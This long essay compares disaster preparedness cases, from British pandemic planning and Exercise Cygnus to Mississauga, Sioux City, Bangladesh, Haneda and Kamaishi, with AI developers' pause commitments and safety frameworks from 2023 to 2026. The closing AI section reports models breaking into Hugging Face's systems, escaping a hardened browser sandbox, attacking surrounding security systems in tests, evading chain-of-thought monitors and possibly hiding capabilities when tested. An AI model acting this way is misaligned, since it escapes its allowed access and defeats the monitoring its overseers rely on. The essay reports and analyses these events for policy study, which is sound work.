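In 2011 the Department of Health wanted scientists to prepare research plans and get ethical and regulatory approval for them before a pandemic. Between 2009 and January 2020 the department committed only about £3.8 million to nine contracts for such projects, which researchers call "hibernated".

British researchers already had an approved protocol for collecting data from hospital patients with any serious new infection. Because it was not limited to influenza, they were able to activate it for COVID-19 in January 2020. By May they had described more than 20,000 patients, which helped doctors see who was most at risk.

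The preparation had gaps. Scientists had to set up the national survey of infections from scratch, although it later won admiration abroad. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, told the Inquiry that researchers had run too few trials of public health measures. As a result, Britain learned much more about drugs than about which restrictions worked.

Stocks of masks and respirators for health workers were also useful against COVID-19, as was the draft legislation. All of these preparations met needs common to many epidemics, whereas the antivirals were useful only against influenza, the disease the planners had expected.

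### The wrong disease, or a plan for show?

There is a good case that British planners prepared for the wrong disease. A 2005 report by the Health Protection Agency found that tracing, quarantine and isolation at home could control SARS even without a rapid test, vaccine or effective treatment. COVID-19 was harder to contain than SARS because people could spread it before they felt ill, but it usually took longer than influenza to cause symptoms, which gave tracers more time. Officials who had judged tracing, quarantine and isolation by their likely effect on influenza therefore underrated their value against COVID-19.

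This explanation leaves out too much, because Cygnus tested influenza plans against influenza and they were still not sufficient. The department had also written that its plans could be adapted for an outbreak such as SARS in health care settings, an idea officials shortened to "ready for flu, ready for anything". That claim is a clear example of what Clarke called an apparent affinity. Influenza and COVID-19 both spread through the air and fill hospitals, but they differ in which drugs work and how much contact tracing can achieve.

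Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that planning for the wrong disease was a smaller error than having "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" instead of one for preventing that effect. Hancock had an interest in blaming the plan, which Hallett noted he had been responsible for since July 2018. But the American guidance supports him, because planners there started from the same virus and still prepared to slow its spread. The American death toll suggests that this better aim does not help much without working tests.

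The 2011 strategy only partly fits Clarke's idea of a fantasy document. It warned that the virus would spread everywhere, that demand for intensive care could exceed supply and that hundreds of thousands of people might die, and it did not promise to control the virus. This is good evidence against Clarke's claim that organizations must pretend to control disasters they have never faced.

The strategy's promise that local services would cope with deaths on that scale was closer to a fantasy, because nobody had shown that they could. The strategy also reassured people about things it did not cover. Ministers could point to a plan, to praise from the World Health Organization and to second place in the index. Hallett observed that if anyone had asked what Britain was prepared for, the only answer would have been the 2011 strategy, whose main purpose was to manage casualties.

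The plan also did harm because its writers had concluded that containment was futile, which gave officials little reason to build the laboratories and tracing teams that might have proved them wrong. This was a different harm from the false sense of safety that Clarke warned about. The plan's overly narrow aim explains more of Britain's failure than the choice of virus or the wish to reassure people, but it does not explain why ministers failed to fix the weaknesses found by Cygnus.

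### After the pandemic

Hallett recommended a new strategy for all kinds of pandemic, reviewed at least every three years. She also called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with each government publishing its findings within three months, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Publication would make it harder for a department to leave actions unassigned, as happened after Exercise Alice.

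In its second report, in November 2025, the Inquiry examined political decisions and judged the response "too little, too late", as NEN's *COVID verdict* reported. Hallett cited modeling suggesting that locking down a week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. She also thought that earlier, milder restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary. The number of deaths depends on the model, but it is hard to dispute that acting earlier matters when cases are doubling every few days. The Inquiry has since published a third report, on the health services, and its last is due by summer 2027.

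In the autumn of 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise Britain had run. Officials worked through the emergence of an invented enterovirus, from the family that includes polio, then attempts to contain it and its wider spread. Pegasus tested containment decisions, which Cygnus had skipped by starting in week seven of its imagined pandemic. Pegasus could not show whether laboratories could process hundreds of thousands of real samples a day.

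Britain's 2011 influenza pandemic strategy remained the country's published plan for six years after the government abandoned it in practice. The Department of Health and Social Care replaced it with the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026.

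## Preparations that worked, 1979 to 2024

British officials did not fix many of the weaknesses exposed by Exercise Cygnus. By contrast, the police in Mississauga, a Canadian city next to Toronto, wrote a new disaster manual after a gas explosion in 1969 and revised it after an air crash in 1972 and a refinery fire in 1978. On the night of 10 November 1979, a freight train carrying propane and chlorine derailed in the city. Within about a day, 216,000 people had left the area, and no resident was hurt.

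### A chlorine leak in Mississauga

The city had no detailed evacuation plan. *Mississauga Evacuates*, a consultants' report by Hilbert, Quinn and Berkley written mainly for nuclear utilities, describes a six-page section on evacuation in the police manual. The section listed what a commander should consider, such as the sick, transport and shelter, but prescribed few specific actions. The manual's main provision was to put one trained officer in charge at the scene, temporarily with more authority than the chief of police.

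At 1:30 a.m. the police chief, Douglas Burrows, learned that the wreck included a tank car with 90 tons of chlorine, and ordered out everyone within 900 meters. As the wind shifted, officials added more zones, 13 in all by 10:55 that night. They used major roads and rivers as boundaries, so people could easily tell whether an order applied to them. The zones held fewer than 17,000 people on average, so officials had far fewer people to move at any one time than the total suggests. More than 90 percent of households had a car. Modern Mississauga's *Part 3 of The History of the Mississauga Train Derailment Remembered* (2019), which gives a slightly higher total of 226,000 people, estimates that 80 percent of households left within an hour of the order.

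Three hospitals and six nursing homes also had to evacuate. Their plans covered moving patients within or out of a building, but not to other institutions. Officials called for ambulances at 2:15 a.m., hours before they needed them, and 139 came within six hours. Mississauga Hospital was empty by early afternoon. Many of its patients went to a hospital in Oakville, which had to evacuate that night. The first reception center for residents was also too close to the wreck.

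Officials handled the news better than their counterparts had at Three Mile Island eight months earlier. Three of them had attended briefings on what went wrong there. A small group of them met beside the wreck, had experts explain the danger in plain language, and gave reporters the same explanation. The group then listened to the broadcasts and corrected mistakes.

The last residents went home on 16 November. According to Heritage Mississauga's *Train Derailment* (2018), a federal inquiry then made 15 recommendations about rail transport.

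### The drill at Sioux City

On 19 July 1989 an engine broke apart on United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people aboard, and cut all three hydraulic systems that moved its controls. The crew steered toward Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crashed on the airfield at about 4 p.m., and 184 people survived.

Two years before the crash of Flight 232, Sioux City had rehearsed the crash of a large airliner, a type that did not normally use its airport, with 150 mock survivors. Haynes (1991), the flight's captain, wrote that the director of emergency services, Gary Brown, was not satisfied and brought more of the surrounding towns into the plan. Dispatchers could then call on those towns without arguing over whose job it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Sioux City Had Its Emergency Rescue Teams at Ready* reported that the emergency services had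 also drilled two weeks before the crash.

After the Sioux City air crash, 34 ambulances came from more than 28 agencies, some of them 60 miles away. Rescuers found about 40 critically injured people, treated them and got them to hospital within 45 minutes, according to Hildreth (1989), in *Disaster Planning Pays Off at Sioux City Air Crash*. Hildreth credited the annual drills and a traffic control plan.

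Firefighting went less well. The two main fire trucks ran out of water within about ten minutes, and the vehicle that should have refilled them could not pump because a plastic part had turned sideways in its hose. Eight minutes later, city fire engines took over, but by then the fire had grown and was spreading into the cabin. Thirty-five people died from smoke. It is unclear whether a working hose would have saved any of them.

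### Cyclones in Bangladesh

The cyclone of November 1970 killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The government and the Red Cross then set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which trains village volunteers to pass on official storm warnings. Forecasters radio each warning to local offices, and the volunteers spread it on foot with megaphones, sirens and flags. They also help people get to a shelter, usually a concrete building on pillars that serves as a school the rest of the year.

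In April 1991 another cyclone killed about 138,000 people, although the volunteers had passed on warnings. Bern and colleagues (1993) surveyed 1,123 people in the affected area and found that everyone who had reached a brick or concrete building survived, while about 22 percent of the others died. The program's warnings worked, but it had far too few shelters, and the survey gave the government an unusually clear reason to build more.

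Cyclone Sidr, of similar strength, killed about 3,400 people in November 2007, and Cyclone Amphan killed fewer than 30 in Bangladesh in 2020. By then the program had about 76,000 volunteers, half of them women. Women had died at much higher rates than men in 1991, and some had been reluctant to leave home or enter a crowded shelter.

The program does not explain the whole decline. Sidr came ashore near a large mangrove forest and at low tide, while the 1991 storm struck near high tide, and Amphan had weakened before landfall. Bangladesh also became richer, with better roads, stronger houses and mobile phones. But survival was directly linked to the shelters in the survey, so they probably explain a good part of the decline.

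### A burning aircraft at Haneda

On 2 January 2024 a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport and hit a Coast Guard plane on the runway. Five of the six people on the smaller plane died. All 379 people on the burning airliner got out, and only one was seriously injured.

According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), the evacuation alarm, the intercom and the public address system all failed, so the captain shouted the evacuation order to attendants at the front. They opened two doors a little over three minutes after the aircraft stopped, and between 340 and 350 people left through them. Attendants at five of the other six doors saw fire outside and guarded those doors so that nobody would open them.

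The attendant at the left rear door could not hear any order. As the smoke thickened, she checked that there was no fire or leaking fuel outside, opened the door on her own judgment and sent out another 20 to 30 people. Japan Airlines had written rules for attendants who receive no immediate order. The captain searched the cabin, found some passengers still waiting near their seats, and left last, about ten minutes after the aircraft stopped. Reuters' *How Japan Airlines crew led 367 passengers to safety* (2024) gave 18 minutes, which included accounting for everybody afterward.

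To get an airliner certified, its manufacturer must show that everyone in a full cabin can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. The evacuation at Haneda took more than six minutes from the opening of the first door. The 90-second test does not include smoke, a broken intercom or passengers who have just been in a collision, so it is better for comparing aircraft designs than for predicting how long a real evacuation will take.

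The measures meant to prevent the collision had failed. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that an automatic system detected the Coast Guard plane on the runway and displayed a warning, but the controllers did not respond.

### Three places in one tsunami

The 2011 tsunami allows a closer comparison because it struck places with different preparations on the same afternoon. In Kamaishi, a city on Japan's northeast coast, more than 1,000 people died or went missing. Five of the city's nearly 3,000 elementary and junior high pupils died, none of them while in a school's care.

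Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, had worked with the city's schools for several years. He taught pupils not to trust the official hazard map, to do the best they could in the circumstances, and to be the first to run. Two neighboring schools in the Unosumai district were outside the flood zone on the map. After the earthquake, the junior high pupils ran for higher ground, and the younger children next door, who had gathered on an upper floor, followed them. They first reached a care home they had used in drills, but it did not look safe, so they kept climbing. The tsunami flooded both schools and the care home.

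Many adults in the same district went to the Unosumai disaster prevention center, a public building that had opened the year before. It was not an official tsunami refuge, but residents had used it in evacuation drills, including one eight days before the tsunami, because older people could reach it more easily than the refuges on higher ground. The city estimated that about 160 people died there. Residents had remembered where to go from the drills, but it was the wrong place. The pupils had also practiced going to a building that flooded, but they had learned to keep watching and move on.

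Okawa Elementary School, in Ishinomaki, was about 4 kilometers from the sea and outside the mapped flood zone. Under its manual, staff were to take pupils to a nearby vacant lot, park or similar place if there was a tsunami, but the manual did not name one. Staff kept the children in the playground for about 45 minutes while they discussed what to do, although there was a hill behind the school. They had just set off toward slightly higher ground by the river when the water came. Of the 78 pupils there, 74 died or were never found, along with 10 of the 11 staff.

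Families of 23 of the children sued. In 2016 a district court blamed the teachers for their decisions in the last minutes. In 2018 the Sendai High Court went further and found the school and the local education authorities negligent before the disaster, because they should have corrected the manual and named a safe place. It rejected the hazard map as an excuse because the school stood beside a large river near its mouth. The court awarded the families about 1.4 billion yen, and the Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 2019.

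Kamaishi's training probably saved lives, but the pupils' survival is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Most schools on the coast got their pupils to safety. Of the 75 children who died in their teachers' care in the whole disaster, 74 were at Okawa, according to the journalist Richard Lloyd Parry's *Ghosts of the Tsunami* (2017). Comparing pupils with the rest of Kamaishi is also unfair, because many of the adults who died were old and could not run. The best evidence for the training is what the pupils did at the care home, where following the drill alone would have killed them.

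### What researchers recommend

Quarantelli published ten criteria for judging how well a community manages a disaster in 1997. In plain words, the people in charge should:

1. Distinguish the needs that the disaster creates from those that the response creates.
2. Carry out the tasks common to most disasters, such as warning and evacuation.
3. Mobilize people and resources effectively.
4. Divide and delegate the work sensibly.
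5. Keep information moving.
6. Make sure the right people can take decisions.
7. Coordinate the organizations involved.
8. Combine improvised methods and groups with established ones.
9. Give the news media suitable information.
10. Run a working emergency operations center.

Mississauga did well on most of these criteria. They are less useful for judging a plan beforehand, since words like "effectively" and "sensibly" are hard to assess until people have acted. Quarantelli meant the criteria for disaster management, which he compared to tactics, and he saw planning as the strategy behind it.

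Quarantelli (1982) argued in *Human Resources and Organizational Behaviors in Community Disasters* that planners often misjudge where trouble will come from. Most victims behave sensibly and help one another, though planners expect them to panic, loot or wait helplessly. The organizations that come to help cause many of the problems. Auf der Heide listed similar false assumptions, including the belief that ambulances will bring in most of the injured, but many people make their own way to the nearest hospital and overcrowd it.

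The successful cases largely support them. Of 586 Mississauga evacuees surveyed, 361 mentioned worrying about looting, but the police confirmed only one group of looters, three men. The administrator of Mississauga Hospital caused its worst delay by turning the ambulances away until Burrows, by then in a helicopter, personally confirmed the order. On Flight 232, the senior flight attendant held off warning passengers because she did not want to alarm them. As a result, the captain told passengers that the attendants had shown them how to brace for the crash before the attendants had done so.

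In 2003, Ronald Perry and Michael Lindell agreed with Eisenhower that planning matters more than the written plan, and they counted training and testing as part of planning. Mississauga's short manual fits this view. The city still states in the opening disclaimer of its current plan that plans are no substitute for up-to-date information and good judgment (City of Mississauga, 2025). But a written plan can matter a great deal when people have little time and no training. At Okawa, the children might have survived if the manual had named a specific hill.

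*Twenty Challenges in Incident Planning* (Karagiannis and Synolakis, 2017) examines how officials plan once an emergency has begun, based on observations of 50 exercises in Greece, France and Malta. Officials had particular trouble getting information from the field, estimating how long resources would take to arrive, and making decisions under uncertainty. Their plans were better when they allowed for likely changes in the situation or let people closer to the scene decide, which is consistent with what happened at Haneda and Kamaishi.

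### The five questions applied to successes

| Question | Mississauga | Sioux City | Bangladesh, 2007 | Haneda | Kamaishi schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone done it at this scale? | Yes, elsewhere | In a drill with 150 mock survivors | Smaller evacuations in earlier storms | Yes, on other aircraft | Only in drills |
| Do the people and equipment exist? | Yes, mostly residents' own cars | Yes, but a water vehicle failed | Many volunteers, still too few shelters | Yes, but the alarm and intercom failed | Yes, high ground within reach on foot |
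| Do the assumptions include bad conditions? | Only in general terms | Partly, through help from other towns | Yes, volunteers could warn people without telephones | Yes, rules for crews who receive no order | Yes, pupils learned that the map could be wrong |
| Have exercises or failures changed the plan? | Yes, after three accidents | Yes, after the 1987 drill | Yes, after 1970 and 1991 | Crews retrain regularly | Lessons drew on tsunamis in 1896 and 1933 |
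| Can people act without negotiating? | Yes, except at one hospital | Yes | Yes, for warnings | Yes | Yes |

None of these preparations was flawless, and equipment failed in two of the five cases. The cases were most alike in that people could act without asking permission. An attendant could open a door, a dispatcher could call another town's ambulances, and a 14-year-old could start running. In New Orleans and at Grenfell Tower, people who saw the problem often lacked either the authority to act on it or a practiced way of doing so.

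These cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they have the same weakness as Clarke's selection of failures. Other organizations may have given their staff just as much freedom and still failed.

### Practiced failures and improvised successes

Some well-practiced arrangements have failed. The Bangladeshi volunteers had almost two decades of experience by 1991, but there were too few shelters to send people to. In 1980 a Saudi airliner with a fire on board landed safely at Riyadh. Its crew had evacuation training and equipment much like those at Haneda, but nobody decided to leave and opened a door in time, and all 301 people on board died.

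Some improvised responses have also worked well. On September 11, 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people away from lower Manhattan in about nine hours, although nobody had planned it. The boats were already in the harbor, their crews knew the water, and the Coast Guard asked them to come. The Mississauga hospitals similarly improvised with existing ambulances and staff who moved patients every day.

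The crew of Flight 232 had a harder task because they had no procedure for losing all hydraulics. Haynes wrote that the four pilots had 103 years of combined flying experience, but none in flying an aircraft in that condition. He gave much of the credit to a United training program, begun in 1980, that taught captains to ask for ideas and other crew members to offer them. The program did not cover that failure, but it helped the crew work out together how to fly the plane.

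Improvisation therefore seems to work best when people already have the equipment and only need to use it differently. It cannot supply missing shelters or, as Britain found in 2020, quickly create a network of laboratories and contact tracers.

### Luck, scale and frequency

Luck was essential in Mississauga, although the manual helped the police use the time they had. The first evacuation order came an hour and 37 minutes after the derailment. During that time, the heat of the burning propane carried the chlorine upward. Hilbert and colleagues wrote that without this heat, a lethal cloud would have spread through the city. No police force could then have moved people quickly enough to prevent deaths. The train had also derailed in one of the few empty stretches on its route, and an exploding tank car flew 677 meters into an open field.

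Haynes put luck first among the reasons anyone survived at Sioux City. The weather was clear, and both hospitals had two shifts of staff because the crash came at a shift change. The local Air National Guard unit was on its one duty day of the month, with 285 trained people at the airport. The tower warned the fire department about 35 minutes before the crash, while most crashes come without warning. Much of the extra staff was there by luck, but ambulances from 28 agencies came because of prior agreements.

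The kind of task matters more than its scale. Bangladesh has moved millions of people, while the staff at Okawa failed to move 78. In all the successes, people moved away from the danger or treated the injured, and nobody had to control the danger quickly. Mississauga's firefighters, for example, let the propane burn for two days. People know how to drive out of town, which also worked before Katrina once Louisiana had fixed its contraflow plan. Controlling the danger can also work, but only after engineers have built and tried the equipment, as with the capping stacks built after Deepwater Horizon.

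The frequency of disasters probably explains more of the difference than scale does. Severe cyclones strike Bangladesh every few years, so volunteers get regular practice and the government soon sees which parts of the program are weak. Okawa's teachers, by contrast, had never faced a tsunami that reached their school.

People who rarely face a danger can partly make up for this by sharing experience. Few flight attendants will ever have to evacuate a burning airliner, but airlines worldwide learn from the same accidents. Japan's investigators published their interim findings on Haneda within a year so that other airlines and airports could use them.

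## AI developers' commitments to pause, 2023 to 2026

In most of the successful responses, people moved away from the danger and nobody had to control it quickly. Pausing work on a dangerous AI model sounds even simpler. Since 2023, the companies building the most capable models have promised to do this if a model becomes too dangerous for their existing safeguards, and to wait until better safeguards are ready.

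Developers made these pause commitments in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) treats the frameworks as emergency preparedness and recommends that Chinese regulators make them compulsory. The paper compares the frameworks more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes, because their main purpose is to prevent the disaster.

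### From threshold to halt

A developer starts with a harm, works out what a model would need to be able to do to cause it, and makes that ability a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two thresholds for hacking. A model at the "High" level can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model at the "Critical" level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

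OpenAI tests a version of each new model that rarely refuses requests, to measure what a determined attacker might get out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards required.

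The threshold in the pause commitment corresponds to the trigger in an ordinary emergency plan, and the safeguards correspond to the resources. Unlike Alyeska's spill plan, for example, the commitment covers the case where the trigger comes before the resources are ready.

### What the developers promised

Anthropic originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a similar promise to governments.

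| | Original promise | Who decides | Later change or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training if safety procedures fall behind | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release nothing above "medium" risk and stop developing anything above "high", counting the effect of safeguards | Company leaders, with board oversight | Since April 2025, may reduce safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
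| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Put work on hold, or take other steps, if a model nears a threshold before safeguards are ready | Internal safety councils | Since February 2025, adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "Not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep risk below set thresholds | Each company, which also sets its thresholds | Voluntary, with no penalty |

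Under its clause about rivals, OpenAI may weaken its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revised framework and that some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

Anthropic's change went further, replacing what Semafor called a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called it the most significant update to the policy so far. Time reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders thought both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments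 related to competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become "less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reported that the company had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but that this had not happened. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

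The argument is serious, but it applied equally in 2023. The most predictable difficulty for a company that pauses is that its rivals will keep going, but Anthropic's original policy allowed for this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A 2024 revision added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The 2026 terms also allow for ordinary competition, but they remove most of the promise. The commitment is now weakest for a company under pressure from competitors, which is also the company most tempted to skip a pause.

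### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic reached one of its thresholds before it dropped the pledge. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established this. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and automatic filters that screen conversations for such help.

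Anthropic did not need to pause, because the safeguards were ready when the model was. But eight days before the release, it had made the standard easier to meet by revising its policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the safeguards among the policy's successes but adds that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". Both judgments seem right, because the threshold led to real protections at a predictable time, and the company relaxed the requirement it was not going to meet.

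Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it acted as though the model had. Alyeska handled uncertainty less well, because its estimate of one large spill every 241 years made planning for one seem less urgent.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent and paused internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while those that did continued.

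OpenAI was already slowing down because a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The expanded monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

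OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer, and had gone from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI also judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

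Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The framework called for a halt only until the company had *specified* Critical safeguards, which it could claim to have begun doing on 7 August. A separate rule required safeguards good enough to protect against severe harm during development, and OpenAI paused the activities that did not meet that standard. On this reading it complied. But anyone who took "halt further development" at face value would have expected all work on Astra to stop, and some of it continued.

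OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and its September announcement, *Path to Astra*, linked to the 2025 edition. OpenAI therefore decided what Critical safeguards should be, built them and approved them within about a month, while the model awaited release. If it had written the standard earlier, the standard would have been harder to fit to the safeguards that were ready.

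The safeguards were substantial. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would still have to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

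OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and this safeguard had become weaker. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that Astra could sometimes escape the monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. Clarke thought organizations had to claim control of dangers they had never faced. OpenAI claimed that its safeguards were sufficient, but it also published this evidence against one of them on the day of the release.

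The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the designers planted no route into the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 runs. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but AISI judged that the results supported the Critical rating for both models. The tests are good evidence that OpenAI was right about the danger, but they don't show whether its protections work, because AISI had switched the safeguards off.

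### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy relies on risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. In August 2026 it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe due to misalignment from very low to low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After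 seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This matters a good deal for the frameworks, which are meant to make safeguards grow with capabilities. If the risk is low because the models are limited, each more capable model reduces the safety margin, and only better safeguards or alignment can restore it. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

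METR disagreed more directly about a second danger, that AI might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report called this risk very low, a conclusion that METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found inadequately supported. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

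Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had revised its threshold for automated research between the two reports. The new threshold may be better, but when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the models have crossed it.

Outside reviewers also depend on the company for what they can publish. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar arrangement the company has begun with METR and three other groups. These reviewers are more thorough than the officials who accepted Alyeska's plan "on paper", but they lack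 those officials' power to refuse permission.

### Reassurance or working rules?

Critics can point out that all three developers loosened or qualified their promises within two and a half years, before anyone had paused for long. On this view, the early frameworks mainly reassured people, including regulators who might otherwise have written stricter rules, and developers weakened them once keeping them might have required a sacrifice. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers do not yet make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to pass.

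Defenders can answer that the frameworks have changed what companies do. Anthropic built stricter safeguards because its policy required them, and OpenAI stopped or delayed valuable training. Both have also helped shape the law. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's voluntary code calls for developers to define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached and to estimate when a model will reach it. That would give developers a reason to specify safeguards earlier than OpenAI did.

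The California law is limited, however, because each developer writes the framework it must follow. Anthropic removed its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. OpenAI published a separate governance framework for legal purposes in May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) noted that some of its internal practices exceed the law's requirements. It is therefore unclear whether a court could ever enforce a commitment to "halt".

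The two sides differ most over whether a company can slow down alone. Early in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that it could not without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Yet by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra notes, and no regulator had ordered them to. These slowdowns show that short, partial pauses are possible, but they are weaker evidence about long ones, because each company delayed only part of its work by a few weeks while its main rival was also slowing down.

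*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that September for companies and countries to "pace" the frontier together. His call is consistent with the company's reasons for dropping its own pledge. An agreement would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone only if each party could check that the others had slowed down, and Cotra doubts that the methods for this exist yet.

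### The five questions

Developers' commitments to pause have so far held for pauses of weeks, but they have not been tested over the months or years that an unsolved safety problem might require.

Commitments to pause need less new equipment than most emergency plans, at least for the pause itself. Alyeska needed skimmers and New Orleans needed drivers, but a developer can stop a training run with the staff and computers it already has. In its research work, OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A safeguard good enough to justify starting again is harder to obtain.

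Competition makes a promise to pause harder to keep, and developers have mostly responded by weakening the promise. Another difficulty, which both companies acknowledge, is that a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested, or hide what it can do. OpenAI's framework calls for assuming the worst plausible score in such cases, which is sensible provided its testers notice that the model is holding back.

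Failures have changed the plans. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI did not monitor all the training runs in which models used tools. Afterward, it required such monitoring for every model at least as capable as Sol. The most important improvements of 2026 were therefore due at least as much to an accident as to a threshold.

If OpenAI's monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the work. This resembles the rules that let a flight attendant at Haneda open a door without an order. But the decision to stop developing a model altogether belongs to the company's leaders. They need nobody's permission to stop, but they would also bear the losses from stopping, and nobody outside the company has a clear right to overrule them if they decide to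 continue.

"Fantasy document" is too strong a term for the frameworks as a whole, since the companies have followed parts of them at real expense. It comes closer to describing Anthropic's original pledge. The company had the means to stop training, but it withdrew the pledge before anyone had tested whether it would stop for long while its rivals continued.

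## AI incident-response plans and the incidents of 2026

An AI incident-response plan covers how to detect, contain, report and correct harm that an AI system has caused, whereas a pause commitment applies before a model has done any harm. The new plans had their first serious trial in 2026, when several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into or misused outside computer systems, mostly while developers were training or testing them.

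### Duties to report

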